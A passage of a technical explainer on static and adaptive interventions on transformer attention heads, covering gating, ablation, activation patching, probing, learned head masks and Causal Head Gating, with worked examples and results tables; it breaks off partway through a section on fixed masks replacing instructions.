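# Static versus adaptive interventions on attention heads for controlling language model behaviour

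## What does it mean to intervene on an attention head?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, adds its prediction to the text and repeats. Most are transformers, a design from 2017 built around attention heads. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from earlier words to the point where the model is predicting the next one, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. While the model runs, researchers can switch a head off, scale its output up or down, or add something to that output. These interventions can change the model's behaviour without retraining.

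An intervention on an attention head is static if researchers choose it once and apply it identically to every input and every generated word. It is adaptive if some part of it depends on what the model is reading or computing at the time. Both kinds require access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. These have roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

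### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each component adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect each other only through what they add to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

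Write $x_j^{l-1}$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$. Head $h$ compares the current position $i$ with itself and every earlier position, and turns the comparisons into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{l,h} = \underset{j \le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(x_i^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h})(x_j^{l-1}W_K^{l,h})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come from training, $d_h$ is the head's internal width, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The head then averages the earlier positions with these weights and passes the result through two more matrices. $W_V$ selects what to carry, and $W_O$ sets how it lands in the residual stream. Up to small changes of notation, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's output as

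$$o_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

and the whole layer, with $H$ heads and feed-forward output $m_i^l$, comes to

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}$$

Both formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling that modern models apply before each block. The sum makes it possible to intervene on a single head. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing one head's term doesn't change the others in that layer. Later layers then receive a different total, and their heads sometimes partly compensate for the missing term.

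### A gate on each head

Now put a number $g$ in front of each head's term:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_{l,h}\, o_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}$$

A gate of 1 leaves a head's output unchanged, 0 removes it, and 0.5 halves it. A static mask is a table of constants, one per head. An adaptive intervention replaces each constant with a function $g_{l,h}(x,t)$ of the input $x$ and the generation step $t$, the number of tokens produced so far.

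The static version goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which put gates of 0 or 1 on the attention heads of two models. One was an English–French translation transformer with six layers of 16 heads in its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. The other was BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words, here fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the translation model's 96 encoder heads, only eight made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when switched off singly, and switching off four of those improved it. When heads were removed cumulatively, least important first, about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could go before performance noticeably suffered. Past that point it fell sharply. Some layers were much more sensitive to pruning than others.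 Reducing the last layer of attention between decoder and encoder to its single best head lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, learned the gates instead of testing heads one by one. They took a translation transformer with six layers of eight heads and added a penalty for every open gate. The gates settled almost fully open or almost fully closed. For English to Russian, closing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. This is a far higher share than Michel and colleagues managed, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Voita and colleagues pruned only the encoder in that experiment, and they kept training it while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the closed ones had done. Both teams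 also measured average quality over a test set, in models built for narrower tasks than a modern chatbot. Such an average can hide a lot, as the example at the end of this section shows.

Some recent models have adaptive gates of their own. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares several designs, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model in which every head has the gate

$$g_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i)$$

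where $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $w$ is a vector set in training and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same head therefore gets a different gate at every token. These gates exist to make the model work better in general, and training sets them along with everything else. Someone who wants to control one behaviour of a finished model has to supply the rule from outside. The gate in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same form and acts after the head has computed its attention weights, so it controls how strongly the head contributes and leaves alone which tokens the head draws on.

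For speed, most implementations stack the raw results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals the sum above, but a gate must act before the multiplication, because afterwards every number mixes contributions from all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports existing code that zeroed a slice after the multiplication, and compares it with the correct version on GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads. On a simple copying task, the head effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), and their five most important heads had none in common.

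### Masking, pruning, rescaling and steering

Masking sets a head's gate to 0 and leaves its weights in place. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this modifies no learned parameters, so removing the mask restores the original model. Pruning permanently deletes the head's weights. Without retraining, a pruned model gives the same outputs as one with the same heads masked, but it is smaller and faster. Michel and colleagues made BERT up to 17.5% faster by pruning half its heads. An adaptive method has to keep the weights, because a pruned head cannot be restored for the next input.

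Rescaling uses any other gate value. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted a gate between 0 and 1 for every head in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, without changing the models' weights. They sorted heads into those that help a task, those that interfere with it and those that make no difference. Although 84% of heads counted as helping or interfering in at least one fitting run, only a small fraction did so in every run. The right gate for one head seems to depend on the gates of the others.

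Steering adds a vector to the head's output, which becomes $o_i^{l,h} + \beta v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\beta$ is the strength. A gate can only scale what the head already contributes, or reverse it if the gate is negative, whereas steering can add a direction the researcher chooses even where the head contributes nothing.

### What to put in place of a missing head

Removing a head's contribution, or ablation, raises the question of what the later layers should receive instead. It helps to split the output, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does, into an average over many inputs and a deviation specific to this one:

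$$o(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, which is the same as closing the gate and steering by the constant vector $\mu$. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with $o(x')$, its output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

Zero ablation is the simplest and roughest method. Training never exposed the later layers to a residual stream without $\mu$, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can give relevant heads inputs unlike those in training, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). Zeroing a head can also shrink the residual stream, by around 5% for a last-layer head in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Normalisation then scales up everything else in the stream to compensate.

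Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to measure how much of the damage is of this kind. They separate deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers wrong information about the input. For each component of GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. Every constant deletes the same information, so any harm beyond that minimum must be spoofing. On a task of finishing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the minimum for the median component was 11.1% of the harm from zero ablation, 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation and 17.7% of the harm from resampling. So for the median component on this task, nearly nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation came from spoofing rather than from the loss of information.

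The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for heads that contribute heavily to a task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B produced a 40.6% drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and mean ablation of the same heads produced a 36.3% drop. Zeroing five random heads produced a drop of about 6%. Mean ablation is also not always the more informative test. *Thinking Sparks!* used it on two different groups of heads, and the score fell from about 60 to about 50 in both cases, so the result did not distinguish the groups.

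Spoofing is a measurement error in studies of what a head does, and a side effect in attempts to control a model. A fixed mask causes this side effect on every input, including those that needed no correction.

### Five choices, each fixed or adaptive

One formula covers everything so far:

$$\tilde{o}_i^{l,h} = g_{l,h} \sum_{j \le i} c_j^{l,h}\, \alpha_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h} + \beta_{l,h}\, v_{l,h}$$

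The new term $c_j$ is 1 for tokens the head can attend to and 0 for all others. Each symbol that describes the intervention can be constant or depend on $x$ and $t$, which gives five separate choices.

| Choice | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads | One list for all inputs | A new list for each input |
| When | At every generated token | Only when some trigger fires, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) |
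| How strongly ($g$, $\beta$) | One value throughout | A value that depends on the model's current state |
| In which direction ($v$) | One vector | A vector computed or picked for the input |
| Which tokens a head may read ($c$) | The same positions every time | Tokens picked by their source or content |

Blocking a token after the softmax, as in the formula, makes the head contribute less. Blocking it before the softmax instead increases the weights on the remaining tokens so that they sum to 1, and the head contributes about as much as before, but using information from those tokens only.

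An intervention can be adaptive in one respect and fixed in the rest. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed heads in 14 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a threshold rule, for instance on the size of a head's output. They kept the rule and the strength fixed but recomputed the list of heads for every input. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and stay within 1% of the original accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Because the list could change with each input, this result does not show that a fixed 12% of heads is dispensable. Similarly, if a comparison between static and adaptive methods changes two of the five choices at once, the result does not show which one helped.

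### Why a constant mask does not have a constant effect

Closing a gate subtracts $o(x)$ from the residual stream, and $o(x)$ depends on the input even when the gate does not. For example, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and nearly inactive on encyclopedia prose. Zeroing this head made the model's predictions much worse on text from GitHub but barely affected them on text from Wikipedia.

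The effect can also change sign from one example to another. When Michel and colleagues estimated how sensitive a model was to each gate, they took absolute values before averaging so that positive and negative contributions wouldn't cancel. A head with an average effect near zero may be useless, or it may help on some examples and harm equally on others.

Ferrando and colleagues show that the score of each candidate answer is a sum of direct contributions from the model's components. This toy example includes only two heads and ignores every other component. A recall head supplies general knowledge, and a copy head boosts the score of any city already mentioned in the text. The candidates are Canberra and Sydney, and Canberra is correct in both cases.

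- **Input A:** "My cousin lives in Sydney. The capital of Australia is"
- **Input B:** "My cousin moved to Canberra. Her flat is in the Australian city of"

| | A: Canberra | A: Sydney | B: Canberra | B: Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall head | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy head | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both heads on | 2 | **4** | **4** | 2 |
| Copy head off | **2** | 1 | 1 | **2** |

With both heads on, the model gets A wrong and B right. Switching off the copy head corrects A and spoils B.

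No constant gate $g$ on the copy head gets both inputs right, because input A needs $2 > 1 + 3g$, which puts $g$ below one third, while input B needs $1 + 3g > 2$, which puts $g$ above one third. Adding a constant gate on the recall head only changes this threshold. Static steering with a fixed push of more than 2 points towards Canberra gets both inputs right, but it would also cause errors on questions where Sydney is correct and leads by less than the size of the push.

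An adaptive gate that closes the copy head on A and leaves it open on B also gets both right, without pushing towards either city. But its rule has to distinguish the two inputs without access to the answers. A rule that mistakes each input for the other gets both wrong, whereas leaving the copy head always on or always off gets one right.

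## How do researchers find the heads behind a behaviour?

In the Canberra example, we already knew which head copied. In a real model, researchers have to find the relevant heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), so trying every possible mask would take $2^{1024}$ runs. Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Some intervene on the model and measure what changes. Others only examine what the heads output, which takes less compute but gives weaker evidence.

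### Switching off one head at a time

The most direct shortcut is to close one gate, run the model on a set of test prompts and compare the result with the intact model. If $M(S)$ is the model's score on the behaviour with the heads in set $S$ switched off, the effect of head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = M(\varnothing) - M(\{h\})$$

Removing each head's output in turn requires only some prompts and a way to score the answers, but all the prompts must be run again for every head. The result also depends on what replaces the removed output. Li and Janson found that using the constant that least harms the model's performance identified the components behind factual recall better than earlier methods.

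A large drop doesn't show that a head is specific to the behaviour. Switching off a head that tracks word order, for example, might hurt arithmetic, translation and refusals. A small drop is ambiguous too, because another head may do the same job or, as with the copy head, the head's good and bad effects may cancel out.

### Copying a head's output between two runs

Activation patching filters out most of the general-purpose heads. The researcher writes two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, and then:

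1. runs the first prompt and saves every head's output;
2. runs the second prompt, which leads to a different answer;
3. runs the second prompt again, substituting the saved output for one head's own.

If the answer moves towards that of the first prompt, the head carries information about the difference between the prompts. A head that does the same thing on both prompts has no effect, since its saved output is about the same as the output it replaces.

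Nam and colleagues, for instance, repeated an earlier test in which each prompt contains ten worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. The second prompt has the same examples with their answers shuffled, so they no longer show what the task is. The heads whose saved outputs from the first prompt restore the right answer on the second carry the information about which task it is.

Copying a head's output from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the head can cause the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the head. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both directions in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether someone had tampered with their activations and, if so, at which of ten marked tokens. In the tampered runs, they had added a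 concept's vector to the residual stream at one of those tokens. The text was identical in the tampered and untampered runs. They then copied head outputs, one head at a time, from the untampered run into the tampered one. Most heads made almost no difference to accuracy, but in each model one or two heads in a single layer had a clearly larger effect, and the researchers called these router heads.

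Such clean pairs are hard to find for most behaviours. Nam and colleagues give the example of two problems from a competition mathematics dataset, one about an infinite sum of cosines and one about the complex roots of an equation. The two share no template, and a model often needs many steps of written reasoning to solve either. Patching also finds only the heads involved in whatever differs within the pair. Nam and colleagues describe it as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that the heads it flags are reliably relevant but it may miss many other relevant heads.

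### Reading contributions from a single run

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each head directly adds to the score of a given next token, like the points in the Canberra example. Let $r_y$ be the vector that the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for token $y$, and let $T$ be the last position in the prompt. Leaving out normalisation, head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes

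$$c_y^{l,h} = o_T^{l,h}\cdot r_y = \sum_{j \le T} \alpha_{Tj}^{l,h}\,\bigl(x_j^{l-1}W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}\bigr)\cdot r_y$$

One run gives this number for all heads. The sum on the right also splits each head's contribution by source token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses that split on prompts in which a user's message contradicts the developer's system message. It flags a head if the user's conflicting instruction contributes more through that head than the developer's instruction does, by at least a small margin.

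The calculation measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it misses heads that work by changing what later layers do, as early heads often do. Zeng and colleagues also apply it only to the first token of the answer. This works well for a conflict such as "answer in English" against "answer in French", where the first word shows which instruction the model followed, but much less well for behaviours that emerge several sentences in.

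Gradient times activation adds the indirect routes. It multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output, which is the same as asking how fast the score changes as the head's gate begins to close:

$$\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial g_{l,h}}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_i o_i^{l,h}\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial o_i^{l,h}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this for every head. Michel and colleagues estimated sensitivity in this way, but with absolute values added. However, the slope at $g=1$ may not predict what happens at $g=0$. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, slightly weakening a head barely changes that probability, even where removing the head would change the answer.

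### Ranking heads with probes

Researchers can use probes to rank heads for truthfulness. They collect true and false answers, record each head's output at the last token, and fit one logistic regression per head to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then rank the heads by how well their probes classify examples not used to fit them. This method runs the model once per example, without any intervention.

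High probe accuracy shows that a head's output contains the information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Suppose a head copies words like "allegedly" to the last position. A probe could use them to predict that an answer is false, but if the later layers don't use them, switching the head off won't change the model's output. Probing can also miss a head that does affect the output. A head that brings the subject of the question to the last position may produce much the same output for true and false answers, so its probe would do no better than chance. Switching that head off would still remove information about the subject that the later layers need.

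In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead criticise these probes for missing information that a linear boundary can't separate. For each head, they train a small network that compresses the head's output into a sequence of discrete codes. They then train one sequence model on the codes from good answers and another on the codes from bad answers. They score each head by how well the ratio of the two models' likelihoods sorts new examples into good and bad. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped with the top 48 from logistic probes.

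Steering with these heads improved truthfulness by an average of 20% (relative) over an earlier method that used linear probes. But REAL also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, so better selection may account for only part of the gain. Its score still measures what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Nam and colleagues point out that a simple probe can miss relevant information, while a complex one can fit accidental patterns.

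### Breaking a head's output into words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, look at which words a head pushes the model towards. They treat the vectors $r_y$ as a dictionary in which every direction has a token attached, and they describe each head's output as a weighted sum of a few entries. For one head, the procedure is:

1. Record the head's output on $n$ prompts and stack the results into a matrix $H$ with one row per prompt. The unexplained part $R$ starts out equal to $H$.
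2. Find the dictionary entry that lines up best with $R$ across all prompts, which is the $j$ that maximises $\lVert R\,r_j \rVert_1$.
3. Refit $H$ by least squares using all the entries chosen so far, and set $R$ to whatever the fit leaves over.
4. Go back to step 2, typically for about 50 rounds.

On trivia questions, the top entries for one head in layer 24 of Mistral-7B were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English", while those for a head in layer 30 were 9, 1, 3, 7 and "five". To rank heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues keep only the entries on a word list, such as country names, and measure how much of the variation in each head's output these entries can explain.

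This method works on many prompts at once and needs neither paired prompts nor labelled answers. The logit lens, a popular older technique, amounts to one round of the procedure on one example, and Basile and colleagues found its descriptions of heads noisier and more repetitive. The method requires a concept with its own vocabulary, such as countries. It doesn't suit a behaviour like agreeing with a user's mistake, because the words involved change with every question. It can also overlook heads whose output matters mainly to later layers. Like a probe, it only describes outputs, so Basile and colleagues checked their selection by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' outputs, which hurt answers about countries more than other answers.

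### Why scores for single heads can mislead about sets

All these methods give each head its own score, and it's tempting to take the top 30 and switch them off together. This goes wrong when heads depend on each other. Take two heads, A and B, and a model whose score on some behaviour depends only on them:

| Heads left on | Score if either head is enough | Score if the behaviour needs both |
|---|---|---|
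| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either head A or head B is enough for the behaviour, switching off only one of them has no effect. Both would then rank at the bottom, although switching off the pair destroys the behaviour. If the behaviour needs both heads, switching off either one lowers the score by 10 points, but switching off both also lowers it by 10, not 20.

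A is sufficient but not necessary in the first case, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues look for a minimal set of heads behind toxic text using the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a measure that combines the two. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han et al. (2025) also describe the heads behind a task as a structured group whose members depend on each other. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) trace the signals that heads pass to one another on a single prompt, and report more coordination across the whole model than they expected.

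### Learning a whole mask at once

The alternative is to let an optimiser choose the heads together. Optimisers work by following gradients, and a gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. The usual way round this is the Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, give each head a trainable number $\ell_{l,h}$ and compute its gate as

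$$m_{l,h} = \mathbb{1}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\ell_{l,h}+\varepsilon}{\tau}\right) > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a logistic distribution, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With this noise, the gate opens with probability $\sigma(\ell_{l,h})$, so training samples many masks. The gate is either open or closed in the forward pass, but the backward pass skips the threshold and uses the gradient of the smooth function inside it, a trick called the straight-through estimator. The temperature $\tau$ affects only that gradient. After training, the gate no longer uses noise, and a head stays on if $\ell_{l,h}>0$.

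Liu and Chu were looking for the heads that make a model repeat sentences from its prompt. With "Paris is part of France." in front of the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the model becomes more likely to produce the sentence about Paris. They trained the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{softplus}\bigl(\bar L_c - \bar L_r\bigr) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{nm}}\,\|\,P_{\text{m}}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_2}{|H|}\sum_{l,h}\bigl(1-\sigma(\ell_{l,h})\bigr)$$

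In the first term, $\bar L_c$ is the average log-probability per token of the context sentence, and $\bar L_r$ is that of the answer the model would give without the context. The term is large when the model is more likely to repeat the context, and approaches zero as the normal answer becomes increasingly more likely than the context sentence. The second term compares the model's predictions on the bare question without the mask ($P_{\text{nm}}$) and with it ($P_{\text{m}}$), and penalises any difference. The third term adds a penalty for every head that the mask switches off. Liu and Chu set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 2.

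A learned mask is limited by its objective. The second term here protects the model's answers to questions without any context, but no term directly protects tasks where the model should repeat the context, such as quoting a document. The mask may also work only on the kind of data it was trained on. Liu and Chu trained one mask for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in, then listed the heads that at least eight of the masks had switched off.

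Zou and colleagues used a variant in which the mask must select exactly $k$ heads. They were looking for "gate heads", which determine whether the model reports any tampering at all. The learned masks clearly beat random heads in every model and in both directions of copying with 32 heads, but not with 16. In the same task, a head-by-head search found the router heads, but the gate heads showed a clear effect only as a fairly large group.

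This experiment also shows that a model can contain information without using it. Zou and colleagues held the gate heads at their untampered values and gave the router heads their outputs from a tampered run, which contain the position of the tampering. The models still answered "none" far more often than in an ordinary tampered run.

### Causal Head Gating

An open gate in a learned mask can mean that the model needs the head, or merely that nothing pushed the gate shut. The method of Nam and colleagues, Causal Head Gating, separates these two cases by fitting the gates more than once. Its gates $G_{l,h}$ can be partly open, and it chooses them by minimising

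$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss of a language model: it is low when the gated model gives a high probability to the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. It opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that do harm. For a head that makes no difference, it exerts no consistent pull. The second part supplies one. The function $\sigma^{-1}(G) = \log\frac{G}{1-G}$ rises with $G$, so a positive $\lambda$ nudges every gate towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ nudges every gate towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep the nudge weaker than the pull of the task. The fitting takes three steps:

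1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$ to get a common starting point.
2. Continue from there with $\lambda > 0$, which gives the gates $G^+$.
3. Go back to the same starting point and continue with $\lambda < 0$, which gives the gates $G^-$.

A head that stays open in spite of the pressure to close is facilitating. One that stays closed in spite of the pressure to open is interfering. One that simply follows the pressure is irrelevant. Each label has a score between 0 and 1, shown here with made-up gate values for three heads:

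| | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| Head 3 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0.93** |

The method needs only example texts, has one parameter per head, and runs in minutes. It can handle long answers with many reasoning steps, for which paired prompts are hard to write. But it shows only that a head matters, not what it computes. A variant that uses two datasets, one to preserve and one to disrupt, gives a little more information about what the head computes. Nam and colleagues used it to separate following instructions from learning from examples.

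The researchers tested the method on syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics, using four Llama 3 models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each combination of model and task ten times from different random seeds. To check the labels, they applied the gates $G^+$ to the model and compared the results with each head fully on and fully off. Switching off the top facilitating heads made the target text less likely, switching off irrelevant heads did almost nothing, and switching off interfering heads made it more likely. This confirms the labels when the other gates are at their fitted values, but switching off one interfering head in an untouched model might not help.

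On syntax and commonsense questions, more than 60% of heads were irrelevant, with scores of at least 0.5, and about a quarter were facilitating. On mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant. These proportions were nearly the same in all four models. Which heads received which label was much less stable. The 84% figure given earlier counts heads that scored at least 0.5 as facilitating or interfering with at least one seed. Few did so with all ten, except in mathematics. The share of facilitating heads, in percent, shows the pattern:

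| Task | Facilitating in | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | at least one fit | 72.1 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| | all ten fits | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Commonsense | at least one fit | 56.6 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| | all ten fits | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| Mathematics | at least one fit | 81.1 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| | all ten fits | 38.3 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.3 |

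The 84% looks high partly because ten fits give every head ten chances. For syntax, about 26% of heads were facilitating in a typical fit. If heads had fixed roles, the same 26% would be facilitating in every fit, and both syntax rows would read 26. If the label were assigned at random in each fit, about 95% of heads would get it at least once and practically none would get it all ten times. The actual figures, about 70% and 1%, fall between these two cases but closer to the random one.

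A head's label could also change between fits. On the syntax task, 72.1% of Llama-3.2-1B's heads were facilitating in at least one fit and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These shares add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of the heads received both labels, nearly always in different fits. Consistently interfering heads were rare, never making up more than 1.3% of a model's heads on any task.

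Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the instability may be noise, since a head with a score near 0.5 can change its label after a small change in score. Either way, a static mask from a single fit is one of many that would work. Keeping only the heads that were facilitating in all ten fits would probably not work, because for syntax that mask would leave only about 1% of the heads on.

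The results agree with activation patching where the two overlap. In the instruction-tuned 3B model, heads that patching had flagged on word tasks such as antonyms and on abstract patterns had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues compared each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits. That is a lenient standard when most heads score highly at least once, but they applied it to both groups.

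### Random heads and held-out data

Altering any 30 heads is likely to change a model's behaviour somehow. When Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of 32 random heads in Mistral-7B, the number of toxic responses to one set of prompts rose by a median of 13%. To test whether the selected heads matter more than others, researchers therefore repeat the intervention on the same number of random heads, which should come from the same layers. Otherwise, the selected heads might have a larger effect only because, for example, interventions in layer 20 do more than interventions in layer 3.

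Basile and colleagues draw ten random sets that exclude the selected heads but have the same number of heads in each layer. Zou and colleagues also draw ten random sets for each size, but from the whole range of layers they had searched, so their sets match the selected heads less closely in depth. With only ten draws, a selected set that was no better than random would still beat all the others one time in eleven, so the size of the gap matters as well as the ranking.

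Researchers also need to measure the effect on data they didn't use to choose the heads. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads has any effect, and each measurement contains random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The head with the best result will still appear to have an effect of about 3.2 points, but its expected effect on fresh data is zero. Comparing it with random heads doesn't solve this problem on its own, because researchers didn't choose those heads for their results on the first dataset.

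Basile and colleagues select heads on training questions and test them on different questions. For toxicity, they also count toxic words that they held out from selection. Zou and colleagues use separate concepts and separate marked tokens for training, validation and testing. They select heads on prompts that number the ten positions with digits, and reuse the same heads on prompts with letters or number words. But they drew all their concepts from a pool they had screened for high accuracy, so the results may not carry over to concepts that models detect less well.

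The instruction-hierarchy work of Zeng and colleagues shows how much these comparisons can add. Their method strengthens the system message and weakens the conflicting user message in the heads that direct logit attribution flags, and it makes a new list for every prompt. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message in 7% to 11% of conflicts, depending on the type of prompt. They then applied the same edit to other choices of heads:

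| Heads edited | Obeys the system message (range over four prompt types) | Output collapses into repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by direct logit attribution | 79.2–85.6% | 0.02% |
| Flagged by gradient times activation | 78.9–86.2% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 80.6–86.3% | 0.29% |
| Random half of all heads | 58.6–69.2% | 0.35% |
| Only the heads that attribution did not flag | 5.4–16.2% | 0.38% |

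Editing a random half of the heads achieves most of the effect of editing the flagged ones, and editing all of them works slightly better than editing the flagged ones on every type of prompt. The first row, compared with 7% to 11%, therefore doesn't prove that the method found the right heads. The advantage of selecting heads is in the last column, where the rates are low for every choice but about 14 times higher for all heads than for the flagged ones. The two attribution methods give nearly the same results, so the direct route to the output seems to be enough for this task.

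The last row is the best evidence that the flagged heads are special. It also suggests why the random half did so well, since on average it contains half of the flagged heads. Neither comparison matches heads by layer, though. Zeng and colleagues give an example where attention to the user's instruction is strongest in the later layers. If the flagged heads are mostly in later layers, the unflagged heads will be mostly in earlier ones, and part of the difference could come from depth. Editing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged heads within each layer would separate the two explanations.

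## What can a fixed mask change in what a model does?

A fixed mask can replace an instruction, keep a subject out of a model's answers or make its language less toxic. It can also damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and researchers notice this only if they test for it.

### A mask in place of an instruction

Given only the sentence "I have never seen such a beautiful sunset.", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replies conversationally with "I'm glad you're enjoying the moment!" When a fixed mask switches off about 200 of its 1,024 attention heads, the model translates the sentence into Chinese instead. With a shuffled mask, which switches off a similar number of other heads, it replies conversationally again.

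Han et al. discovered this effect and showed it in several models and tasks. The sunset example comes from a personal blog post, *【论文复现】Heads Up* (the bracketed words mean "paper reproduction"), whose author reran the code that Han et al. released. The post is a weaker source than a paper, and each of its tests uses only 100 examples, but it includes the code and the raw scores.

The mask is trained with the same Gumbel-sigmoid method that Liu and Chu used, but the goal is simpler. Training maximizes the probability of the desired output when the instruction is missing. The training data here were about 9,900 English sentences and their Chinese translations. Each head's trainable number starts near 4, so its gate is initially open about 98% of the time.

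The blog compares the mask with an ordinary instruction. It scores translations with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the overlap between the output and a reference translation. It scores antonyms by the share of correct answers.

| Task | Neither | Instruction only | Mask only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chinese to English | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
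| Antonyms | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

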